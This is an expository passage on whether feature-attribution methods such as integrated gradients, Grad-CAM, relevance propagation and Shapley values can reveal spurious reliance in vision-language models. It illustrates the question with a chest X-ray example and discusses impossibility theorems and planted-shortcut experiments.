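# Can feature-attribution explanations reveal spurious reliance in image-and-text models? Methods and evidence

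## Feature attribution, spurious reliance and the kinds of ground truth

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by giving each part of that input, such as a word or a small square of an image, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Drawing these numbers over an image in colour produces a heatmap. The explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning they are computed after training, without changing the model. People use them to debug models and to check whether a model reaches its answers in an acceptable way.

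Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and a text together and return an answer, or a score for how well the two match. Suppose a hospital gives a VLM a chest X-ray and the question "Does this X-ray show an enlarged heart?" The answer comes back as yes, and a heatmap for that answer is brightest over the heart. A doctor would probably find this reassuring. But the same answer and the same picture could come about in several ways:

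- The model compared the width of the heart with the width of the chest, which is roughly what a radiologist does.
- The model used a hospital tag in the corner of the film. Most patients from that hospital in the training data had enlarged hearts, and the attribution method put its scores in the wrong place.
- The wording settled the matter. If people mostly asked about enlarged hearts when there was one, "yes" is a good guess with no X-ray at all, and the heatmap shows only where the image made what little difference it made.
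- The heart, the tag and the wording all pointed to yes, and any one of them would have been enough.

The model may answer correctly in all of these cases, but it can fail later when the hospital changes its tags or a doctor rephrases the question. Spurious reliance is a model's use of a feature that predicts the label in its data but has no valid connection to the task. The feature or rule the model depends on is called a shortcut.

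### From an X-ray and a question to a probability

A typical VLM has three parts (*FlowCut*, 2025). A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers. A connector converts these tokens into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens together with the text tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates its answer one token at a time. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, produces 576 visual tokens per image (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, *From Redundancy to Relevance*, 2024). These form a 24 by 24 grid, so a small hospital tag might fill only one or two cells of a heatmap at that resolution.

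An attribution method needs a single number to explain. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, write the image as a set of patches $I=\{p_1,\ldots,p_m\}$ and the text as a set of tokens $T=\{t_1,\ldots,t_n\}$, and treat the VLM as a function $f(I,T)$ whose value, between 0 and 1, is the probability of a chosen answer. For "yes" this can be the probability of one token. For a longer answer $y_1,\ldots,y_k$ it is the product of the token probabilities,

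$$f(I,T)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(y_i\mid I,T,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer that comes before token $i$. Some VLMs, of which CLIP is the best known, generate no text. They encode the image and the text separately and return a similarity score, and the attribution then explains the similarity.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst states which model score they explain, for which output, what stays fixed, how generation proceeds, and which features may receive a score. If the VLM writes "The heart is enlarged" instead of "yes", the words "The heart is" are output, but they are also input to the prediction of "enlarged", so a method may correctly give them a large share of the credit. In one text-only model, Nguyen found that the model's own earlier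 tokens took 29% of the attribution, against 25% for the question. Such scores describe how the model predicts each token given the earlier ones, so they don't show that the prompt hardly mattered to the answer as a whole.

If only a VLM's image patches can receive a score, and the software rescales the map by its highest value, some region will look bright however little the image contributed. Zhang and colleagues rescale their heatmaps this way. The heart can therefore look bright even if the model's "yes" came almost entirely from the wording.

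### How attribution methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output would change if the input value $x_i$ changed slightly. Many implementations multiply it by $x_i$. Gradients miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x=1$. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, so $x$ scores zero even though it alone caused the change. Similarly, a heart so large that enlarging it slightly would not raise the probability of "yes" could get a score near zero.

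Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the enlarged-heart question, this is more useful than the map itself. If the question is held fixed, the baseline is a black image, and the probability of "yes" is 0.90 for the black image and 0.95 for the X-ray, then the image scores sum to 0.05, which suggests that the answer depends mostly on the wording. With this baseline, however, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero wherever the X-ray is black, so those pixels score zero even if the model used them.

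In practice, software approximates the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues give a working range of 20 to 300 gradient calls. Ky and colleagues used five steps in their benchmark, which took about 300 GPU hours. Any poor results for integrated gradients with so few steps may be partly due to approximation error.

Grad-CAM works on the model's internal features. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced it for convolutional networks, a type of image model, where it uses the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer. Versions for VLMs usually take a layer of the language model instead. Let $F_i^k$ be the value of feature $k$ at image token $i$, and let $z$ be the logit of the answer token, meaning its raw score before conversion into a probability. In the form that *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025)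 sets out, the method averages the gradient of each feature over all $n$ token positions and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial z}{\partial F_i^k},\qquad \mathrm{heat}_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kF_i^k\Big).$$

Because of Grad-CAM's final ReLU, a region that lowers the score for "yes" looks as blank as a region with no effect. It is also unclear how much such a map can explain when the model has to combine image and language. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for VLMs on surgical images, applies Grad-CAM to single generated tokens and treats the result as a soft indication of where the model focused that does not capture all of its reasoning.

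Attention maps seem to offer a shortcut past all this calculation. Transformers, the networks inside most current VLMs, pass information between tokens by attention: at each layer, every token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that sum to one. The intuition, which *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) spells out, is that a larger weight means heavier dependence. One can simply plot the weights from the answer's position to the image patches at a single layer. Attention rollout combines the layers. It averages the attention matrices of a layer into $\bar W^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix because each token also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the results from the first layer to the last:

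$$\mathrm{Rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\big(\bar W^{(l)}+\mathrm{Id}\big).$$

The intuition is only partly right. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) repeats an objection from earlier work on language models, that different attention maps can lead to the same prediction. For VLMs, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that attention tracks the importance of image tokens to some extent, but that many tokens with high attention are unnecessary. Attention weights are also not specific to an answer, so when the model is about to produce its one-word reply, the rollout map is the same whether one wants to explain "yes" or "no". A gradient-weighted variant of rollout fixes this by multiplying the attention by the gradient of the chosen answer.

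Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the output score, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the input, with the aim of keeping the total constant from layer to layer. For a linear step $z_j=\sum_iw_{ji}x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j ,$$

where the small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the division stable. Transformers contain operations for which this rule works badly, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive new ones. Attention multiplies a weight by a value, so each of the two factors receives half of the relevance. For the softmax function, which turns raw scores $x_i$ into weights $s_i$ that sum to one, a first-order approximation gives $R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\big(R_i^{\text{out}}-s_i\sum_jR_j^{\text{out}}\big)$. Normalisation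 layers pass relevance through unchanged. The scores can be negative, so AttnLRP can show evidence against an answer as well as evidence for it.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation because its rules depend on how a network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. This may matter little to an auditor examining one network, but it means that the scores are partly a product of the rules. The rules used in practice can also differ from the recommended ones. Ky and colleagues had to leave out a rule that the method's designers recommend for vision layers because it produced invalid numbers in the models they were studying.

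Masking methods need no access to the internals. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, give the general form. Choose a set $S$ of image regions to keep, let $m(S)$ be the mask that is 1 on those regions and 0 elsewhere, and fill the rest from a baseline image $x_0$:

$$x_S=m(S)\odot x+(1-m(S))\odot x_0 ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Occlusion covers one region at a time and takes the fall in the model's output as that region's score. RISE draws many random masks $M_1,\ldots,M_N$ and gives each pixel $u$ a score proportional to $\sum_jf(x\odot M_j)\,M_j(u)$, so a pixel does well if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts, belong to the same family.

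Gu and colleagues also distinguish how sufficient a set of regions $S$ is, $f(x_S)$, from how necessary it is, one minus the output when the model is given everything except $S$. If the heart and the tag in the X-ray would each produce a "yes" alone, then each is sufficient and neither is necessary, and covering them one at a time would give both a score of about zero. Searching over combinations of regions can find such cases, but the number of model runs in a greedy search grows with the square of the number of regions.

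The last two methods were built for VLMs. LLaVA-CAM, from Zhang and colleagues, is close to Grad-CAM. It sums the logits of the answer tokens, computes the gradient-weighted map over the image tokens, repeats this for several copies of the image with random noise added, and averages the maps. The choice of layer matters a lot. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) traces image information as it moves into the question's tokens and from there to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that beyond a certain depth they could delete the image tokens without hurting accuracy. A heatmap from a very deep layer would cover positions that no longer influence the answer, so Ky and colleagues took their LLaVA-CAM maps from layer 7.

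The other is the Token Activation Map (TAM). Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, multiply the visual features $F^v$ by the weights $w_t$ that the model uses to score answer token $t$, and keep the positive part, $A_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(F^vw_t)$. They noticed that the maps of later words are affected by earlier ones. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. TAM therefore estimates this interference with a map $E_t$, which averages the maps of all earlier tokens, weighted by how closely each token relates to $t$. It subtracts a multiple of $E_t$ to get $A_t-sE_t$, with $s$ chosen by least squares, and then applies a filter that removes isolated specks.

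This makes sense for locating a fork, but less clearly for auditing the word "yes" in the X-ray example. The question's word "heart" is part of the context there, so TAM may subtract a pattern that was part of the evidence for the answer. How much it subtracts would depend on how strongly the model relates "heart" to "yes".

### Forms of spurious reliance

Some shortcuts would be hard to recognise even in a perfect heatmap. The hospital tag is an easy case because it is a local visual cue that a correct map would highlight.

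Other visual cues are diffuse. Suppose staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine whose images are slightly blurred. Blur then predicts an enlarged heart and appears in every patch of the image. A heatmap's scores might fall along sharp boundaries, where blur makes the most difference, including the outline of the heart. A viewer would see the heart highlighted and have no reason to suspect the portable machine.

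A language prior is what a model can guess about the answer from the text alone. It can be strong. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) reports that removing the visual information lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in 7.5% of samples on one benchmark and 25.3% on another. Using a language prior is legitimate when the text contains the answer. In the hospital it is a shortcut, because a doctor's wording does not change the size of the patient's heart. Language priors often lead to redundancy, where either the image or the text alone is enough to answer. If the request begins "Patient with known cardiomegaly" (the medical term for an enlarged heart), a model could reach "yes" from either source. In synergy, the answer requires both. To answer "Is the device on the left?", a model needs the film to locate the device and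 the question to know which side to check.

A VLM can also match words to objects while ignoring the relation between the objects. Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged when it is wider than about half the chest, so the question is about a proportion. A model might connect the word "heart" with the heart in the image and answer "yes" because there is a heart. A heatmap over the heart would then be accurate, since the model did use that region, but it would not show whether the model compared the heart's width with the chest's.

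### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model used, while plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see. A heatmap over the heart is about as plausible as an explanation of the X-ray answer can be, but nobody can tell from the picture alone whether it is faithful. If the model used the tag, an auditor needs the faithful heatmap, even though it will look wrong to the doctor.

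An attribution map can be highly plausible without being faithful to the model at all. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, point out that an ordinary edge detector can produce a convincing map. It would trace the heart and ribs on any X-ray without using the model whose answer it supposedly explains.

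Researchers nevertheless often measure plausibility. Li and colleagues score TAM by how much its maps overlap with human-drawn outlines of objects, and they acknowledge that this tests plausibility. They chose this measure because masking an image changes the words a VLM generates, which leaves no stable output to compare. This argument has some force for long captions, where one changed word alters everything after it. It seems weak for the X-ray question, because one can keep "yes" as the target and recompute its probability for each masked image, as Ky and colleagues do. For longer outputs, Nguyen similarly recommends rescoring the original text instead of generating a new one.

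The choice of measure also affects which methods researchers develop. A method tuned for overlap with objects will tend to become good at finding objects, and Ky and colleagues suspect that this has happened to both TAM and LLaVA-CAM. Such a method would highlight the heart when someone asks about the heart, regardless of what the model relied on.

### Four references for what the model used

Checking faithfulness requires ground truth, meaning an independent reference for what the model used. This is hard to get. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated errors by the model from errors by the attribution method and artefacts from altering the data. Later researchers have mostly used four kinds of reference, each of which needs an assumption to tell these apart.

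One option is to plant a shortcut. Experimenters add a tag to the training X-rays that show enlarged hearts, train a model, confirm that its answers follow the tag, and then check whether the heatmap highlights it. The assumptions are that the model relies on the tag in the way the experimenters think, and that a method that finds the tag would also find shortcuts nobody planted.

Ablation can be applied to an existing model. The tester removes or masks the regions with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. This assumes that the probability changes because information was removed, not because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. To reduce that risk, Ky and colleagues blur patches heavily instead of blacking them out. Blurring doesn't address redundancy, however. If the wording alone is enough to produce the answer, masking the correct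 region changes the probability very little.

Counterfactual inputs are realistic, edited versions of the original that differ from it in one meaningful respect, such as the same X-ray without its tag or with a heart of normal size. The tester assumes that the edit changed nothing else the model can detect.

Expert annotation compares the heatmap with regions that a specialist has marked. Wang and colleagues use MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with written findings and boxes around the matching areas, to evaluate explanations of CLIP. This comparison assumes that the model used the region the expert marked. Achtibat and colleagues, who make a similar comparison with marked passages of text, concede that this is "not entirely accurate but sufficient for identifying a trend". The inaccuracy is a minor problem when ranking methods on a sound model but a much larger one when looking for spurious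 reliance, because the question is then whether the model used the expert's region at all. If the model relied on a hospital tag, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the tag would fall outside the radiologist's box and count as a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that high scores in an irrelevant area can come from a poor attribution method or from a flawed model.

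## What an attribution score can show in theory

The four kinds of reference test whether a method's scores are faithful. A separate question is how much an auditor could learn from the scores if the method worked exactly as designed, and part of the answer comes from mathematics alone.

### Two games with the same Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. For a VLM, the players are parts of the input, and the payout $v(S)$ is the model's output when it sees only the parts in the set $S$, with a mask over the rest. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes the calculation as a procedure: put the parts in some order, add them one at a time, and credit each part with the change in output when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ parts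 this comes to

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

The Shapley value is the only attribution rule that has these four properties together. The scores sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, which is the same property as completeness. Parts that contribute equally to every set get equal scores. A part that never changes the output gets a score of zero. The scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each function.

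Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, treat each modality as one player, so that the whole image plays with the whole text. The formula then shrinks to

$$\phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{text})+v(\text{image})-v(\text{neither})\big],$$

and the same with the roles exchanged for the text. They add a second quantity, the interaction between the two:

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{image})-v(\text{text})+v(\text{neither}).$$

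This is positive when the combined effect of image and text is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Hu and colleagues use a model's accuracy over a dataset as $v$, but the formulas apply equally to the probability of one answer to one question.

Suppose the probability of "yes" is always 0 or 1, and is 0 when the model sees neither the X-ray nor the question. For "Is the device on the left?", the model needs both to answer "yes", so $v(\text{both})=1$ and the other values are 0. Adding the image first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is 1/2, as is the text's. For the request that begins "Patient with known cardiomegaly", the X-ray or the wording alone would produce a "yes". Adding the image raises the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so the image and the text again get 1/2 each. The interaction is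 $1-0-0+0=+1$ in the first case and $1-1-1+0=-1$ in the second.

| Case | v(neither) | v(image) | v(text) | v(both) | Shapley value, image | Shapley value, text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Effects add up | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Text overrules image | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

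From the equal scores alone, an auditor might conclude that the model had combined the X-ray with the question, but in the second case it could have answered without the X-ray. The interaction alone isn't enough either. In the last row, the X-ray suggests "yes" but the request mentions a normal heart, and the model's answer matches the request. The interaction is −1, as it is for redundancy, and only the Shapley values separate the two cases. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which computes interactions between single patches and single words, therefore treats a negative value as a sign of either conflict or redundancy.

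Shapley values lose information because there are too few of them. Taking one of the four outputs as the baseline leaves three independent numbers, and two Shapley values cannot encode all three. The gap widens quickly with more parts. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that adding interactions among ever larger groups of features eventually recovers $v$ exactly, but this requires a number for every subset. Even for one patch and one word, computing the exact interaction means averaging the four-term difference over all subsets of the other parts. This takes on the order of $2^{m+n}$ model runs for $m$ patches and $n$ words, so Ky and colleagues approximate the interaction in their synergistic faithfulness metric.

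The results also depend on how "neither" is defined. Hu and colleagues replace one missing modality with zeros, but when both are missing they use the most common answer instead of the model's prediction, because the prediction for an all-zero input can depend on arbitrary details of training. If most answers in the hospital's data were "yes", $v(\text{neither})$ would become 1. All four values in the redundant case would then be 1, so the Shapley values and the interaction would be zero.

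The interaction also depends on the scale of the output. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) measures the interaction in a model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue slides and gene activity. It uses the logarithm of the risk, because the exponential in the risk itself would create an interaction even if the model only added its two sources of evidence. The same thing happens with VLMs. Suppose the logit for "yes" against "no" is 0 with neither input, 2 with either one alone and 4 with both. The interaction between the logits is zero, but the corresponding probabilities are about 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which give an interaction of −0.28. For the same model and the same X-ray, an auditor could therefore report independent evidence using logits or substantial redundancy using probabilities.

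### What an attribution claim has to fix

Nguyen uses the term "Attribution Contract" for the full set of choices that an analyst has to state, and illustrates it with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est". If those French words are held fixed, meaning that they stay in the input unchanged but cannot receive a score, most of the credit goes to "black". Both maps are correct answers to different questions.

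Nguyen measured how much the choices matter by running integrated gradients on a text-only model for 120 short questions. The prompt-token rankings for the answer token's logit and for its probability correlated at only 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings for log-probability and probability correlated at 0.47, although these two scores always rank the possible answers identically. These figures come from one attribution method and may well be different for VLMs, but the logit example above doesn't depend on the kind of model.

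In the X-ray example, attribution scores can't expose a language prior if the question is held fixed and only the image patches are scored. An auditor who suspects one has to score the question's words too.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes a similar case for attribution in general. It classifies methods by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the real input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for conserving the total. It traces known problems, such as disagreement between methods, to these choices and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting them seems clearly worthwhile, but the scores may still be unable to answer a precisely stated question.

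### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether someone who sees only a model's attribution scores can work out how the model behaves near a given input. One of their examples, which is very close to the hospital tag, is whether the model's output responds to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

They set this up as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis, the output does not respond when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. Under the alternative, it responds by at least some amount $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ be the sets of models that satisfy each hypothesis. The user applies a rule $h$ to the scores $\Phi(f)$, and $h$ gives the probability of declaring that the model responds. The quality of the rule depends on its worst case in each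 set:

$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(0)}}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(1)}}h(\Phi(f)).$$

The theorem covers attribution methods that meet two conditions. The first is completeness, where the baseline output is the average $\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$ if the baseline $\mu$ is a set of training examples instead of a single black image. The second is linearity, which requires that when a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

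There are also requirements on the setting. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the interval of interest. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour under test with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this last requirement if they are large enough. Bilodeau and colleagues then prove that, for every rule $h$,

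$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}.$$

A coin flip achieves a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and always declaring that the model responds achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. So no rule based on these attribution scores can guarantee a better trade-off than a rule that ignores the model.

A single feature is enough to see why. Let $t$ be the brightness of the tag, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose it is 0.8 in the X-ray and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(0.8)-f(0)$. Consider three models whose output is 0 at $t=0$:

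- Model A rises steadily to 0.8 at $t=0.5$ and stays there. The score is 0.8, but small changes around $t=0.8$ have no effect.
- Model B is $f(t)=t$. The score is again 0.8, and every change in brightness changes the output.
- Model C climbs to 0.8 at $t=0.4$, falls back to 0 at $t=0.8$ and stays at 0. The score is zero, yet dimming the tag from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the output to 0.2.

The general proof shows how to build a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score, for any number of features. A zero score therefore does not mean that the model ignores a feature, and a positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that people do draw such conclusions. In one study of cancer drug trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

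Removing the tag entirely lowers the output by 0.8 in both model A and model B, which is exactly the score. With only this one feature to consider, an auditor could reasonably say that the models agree on what matters. The theorem does not cover a change all the way to a single black baseline, since that baseline must lie outside the interval. With several features, however, the score can differ from the effect of removing a feature. In the redundant game, removing the image from the full input does not change the output, but the image's Shapley value is 1/2.

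The plain gradient does better on the local question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, it can separate with perfect specificity and sensitivity the models that respond to a feature from those that do not. It would therefore distinguish A from B, but it would also give the tag a score of zero in model A, which is the levelling-off problem that integrated gradients was designed to solve. An earlier paper, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), explains part of this conflict. It shows that no map can both be complete and depend only on the model's local linear behaviour, because a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D+1$ parameters and a map has only $D$ numbers.

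### How far the theorems reach

Under the theorem, a rule fails if it is wrong about even one model in the class, including a model that no training run would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues show that there are uncountably many counterexamples, but this is little evidence of how often training produces one. SHAP or integrated gradients could still be right about most hospital models, but completeness and linearity, which people often cite as reasons to trust these methods, don't guarantee this.

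They also offer evidence about typical cases. For the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x=1$ between a quarter and half of the time. That is a high error rate for such simple functions, but it is still better than random guessing.

Their experiments are less favourable to attribution. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, three of them image datasets, and tested whether the size of a feature's score predicted how strongly the output responded to changing that feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to random on images. Each feature in the image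 tests was a single pixel, whereas a hospital tag covers many pixels and an auditor wants to know what happens when the whole tag is removed. I would therefore not take these results as strong evidence about whether a heatmap can find a tag.

Many heatmaps fall outside the theorem. Grad-CAM discards negative values and attention rollout does not explain a particular answer, so neither satisfies completeness. Nguyen found that integrated gradients can also fall outside it in practice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the scores missed the required total by a median of 47% even with 200 integration steps. Fixing the choice of subnetworks reduced this to 17%. The same model's rankings still beat random ones for 91% of answer tokens in a test that removed the top-scoring tokens. This suggests that a method's rankings can be useful even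 when it fails an axiom, although falling outside the theorem does not make a method reliable.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally whether an explanation lets its recipient rule out any behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone did not. The answer depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. For arbitrary differentiable functions, gradients rule out nothing, even with a limit on their size, because the model can change abruptly just beyond the input. They become informative once there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth has a known limit. Collecting explanations for any finite number of additional inputs does not help.

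Günther and colleagues also count only what the recipient can exclude with certainty, and leave arguments from high probability to future work. They prove their results for tabular data and say that explanations can still be useful heuristics for debugging. A trained VLM is presumably much better behaved than an arbitrary function, but a heatmap alone doesn't show how much better.

Features that always occur together create another obstacle. Suppose every X-ray with the hospital tag is also blurred. One training run might produce a model that relies on the tag, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the blur. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that in such conditions no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Averaging over many trained models restores stability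 by leaving such features tied. This is of limited help to an auditor, because the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the particular model the hospital is using.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that the auditor's question is unanswerable. Once it is precise enough, one can run the model on altered inputs and look. For a single feature, their procedure tries $n$ random values within the chosen range and declares that the model responds if the output moves. Suppose the model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. The test then has

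$$\mathrm{Spec}=1,\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

With $L=1$, a 5% range for the feature and a 1% change in output as the threshold, the bracket equals 0.6, and five queries give a sensitivity of about 92%. But the number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a ten-pixel watermark and the same thresholds, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to get sensitivity above 90%.

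Doing this for every pixel of a real tag would be impractical, and the Lipschitz constant of a large VLM is usually unknown. It takes much less computation to answer the narrower question of whether this tag changes this answer. An auditor can run the model on the X-ray with the tag and again with a realistic patch of background in its place. But the auditor must first suspect the tag. A heatmap could help by suggesting candidates, even if it cannot settle whether the model relies on them. This is a lower standard than the one the theorems apply.

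### Location and property

Even a map that reliably highlights the right place doesn't show what information the model used there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a photograph that a model classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. Rudin makes the same objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that knowing where a network looks doesn't tell the user what it does with that part of the image.

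Masking methods can't separate features that their players hide together. Hiding the hospital tag removes its colour, shape and lettering. One model might respond only to the tag's colour and another only to its lettering. If the two models' outputs match both when the tag is visible and when it is hidden, they have the same $v(S)$ for every set of patches $S$, and therefore the same Shapley values and interactions. More computation can't distinguish them, so the auditor has to define different players, for example by changing the colour while keeping the lettering.

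Blur is a harder case because it has no location. Suppose a model can recognise the portable machine's blur from any one of 576 patches. The first patch added then gets all the credit, and each patch is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/576, or about 0.002. The correct heatmap is therefore uniform, and once software rescales it, a viewer would see either an evenly bright image or the approximation's small errors. Researchers can test how attribution methods handle this by adding blur to training images as a spurious cue.

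Heatmaps may even draw attention away from such properties. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps mentioned features such as legs and tails much more often than those who did not, and general attributes such as background and colour less often. The study suggests heatmaps might prime people to discount whatever the maps cannot highlight.

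Achtibat and colleagues address this by dividing the relevance by concept. Their method passes relevance backwards through one internal channel of the network at a time, which gives a separate heatmap for each channel. It then finds other images in which that channel was especially relevant, so that a person can guess what the channel detects. For the woodpecker, a dotted texture was the most relevant feature, ahead of anything on the head. The method can therefore show much of what the model used, but it still relies on people to name the channels, and Achtibat and colleagues describe their labels as subjective. A channel that responds to blur might be hard to name from a handful of example images.

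### Whether the reliance is spurious

Even if an auditor has established beyond doubt that the model relies on the lettering on the tag, an attribution method cannot show that this reliance is spurious, because that depends on the task and the method has only the function $f$ to work with. If the question were "Which hospital took this X-ray?", the lettering would be the best evidence available, and it could receive the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues' formal test for spurious features likewise tests only whether the output responds to a feature, and the user has to judge whether the model should ignore it.

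This judgement is easy for a hospital tag but harder for a pacemaker, which is visible on a chest X-ray and more common in people with heart disease. A model that answers "yes" partly because of the pacemaker is using real medical evidence about the patient, but it isn't measuring the heart. That may be acceptable if the hospital wants an estimate of the patient's risk, but probably not if it wants a second opinion on the size of the heart. The pacemaker's attribution score would be the same in both cases.

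## Experiments with shortcuts planted in image classifiers

Researchers have planted several shortcuts, including blur, in image classifiers, which take only an image and choose a label from a fixed list. They contaminate the training data, confirm that the model relies on the planted signal, and then check whether its heatmaps show it. Later tests on vision-language models, such as the GridVQA-X benchmark, follow the same design.

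### Confirming that the model uses the shortcut

In an early experiment of this kind, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had learned to rely on the background. They counted a heatmap as correct if it gave all of its scores to the background.

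In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute this. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. Either part of an image was usually enough to classify it, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right even though the experiment would have counted it as wrong.

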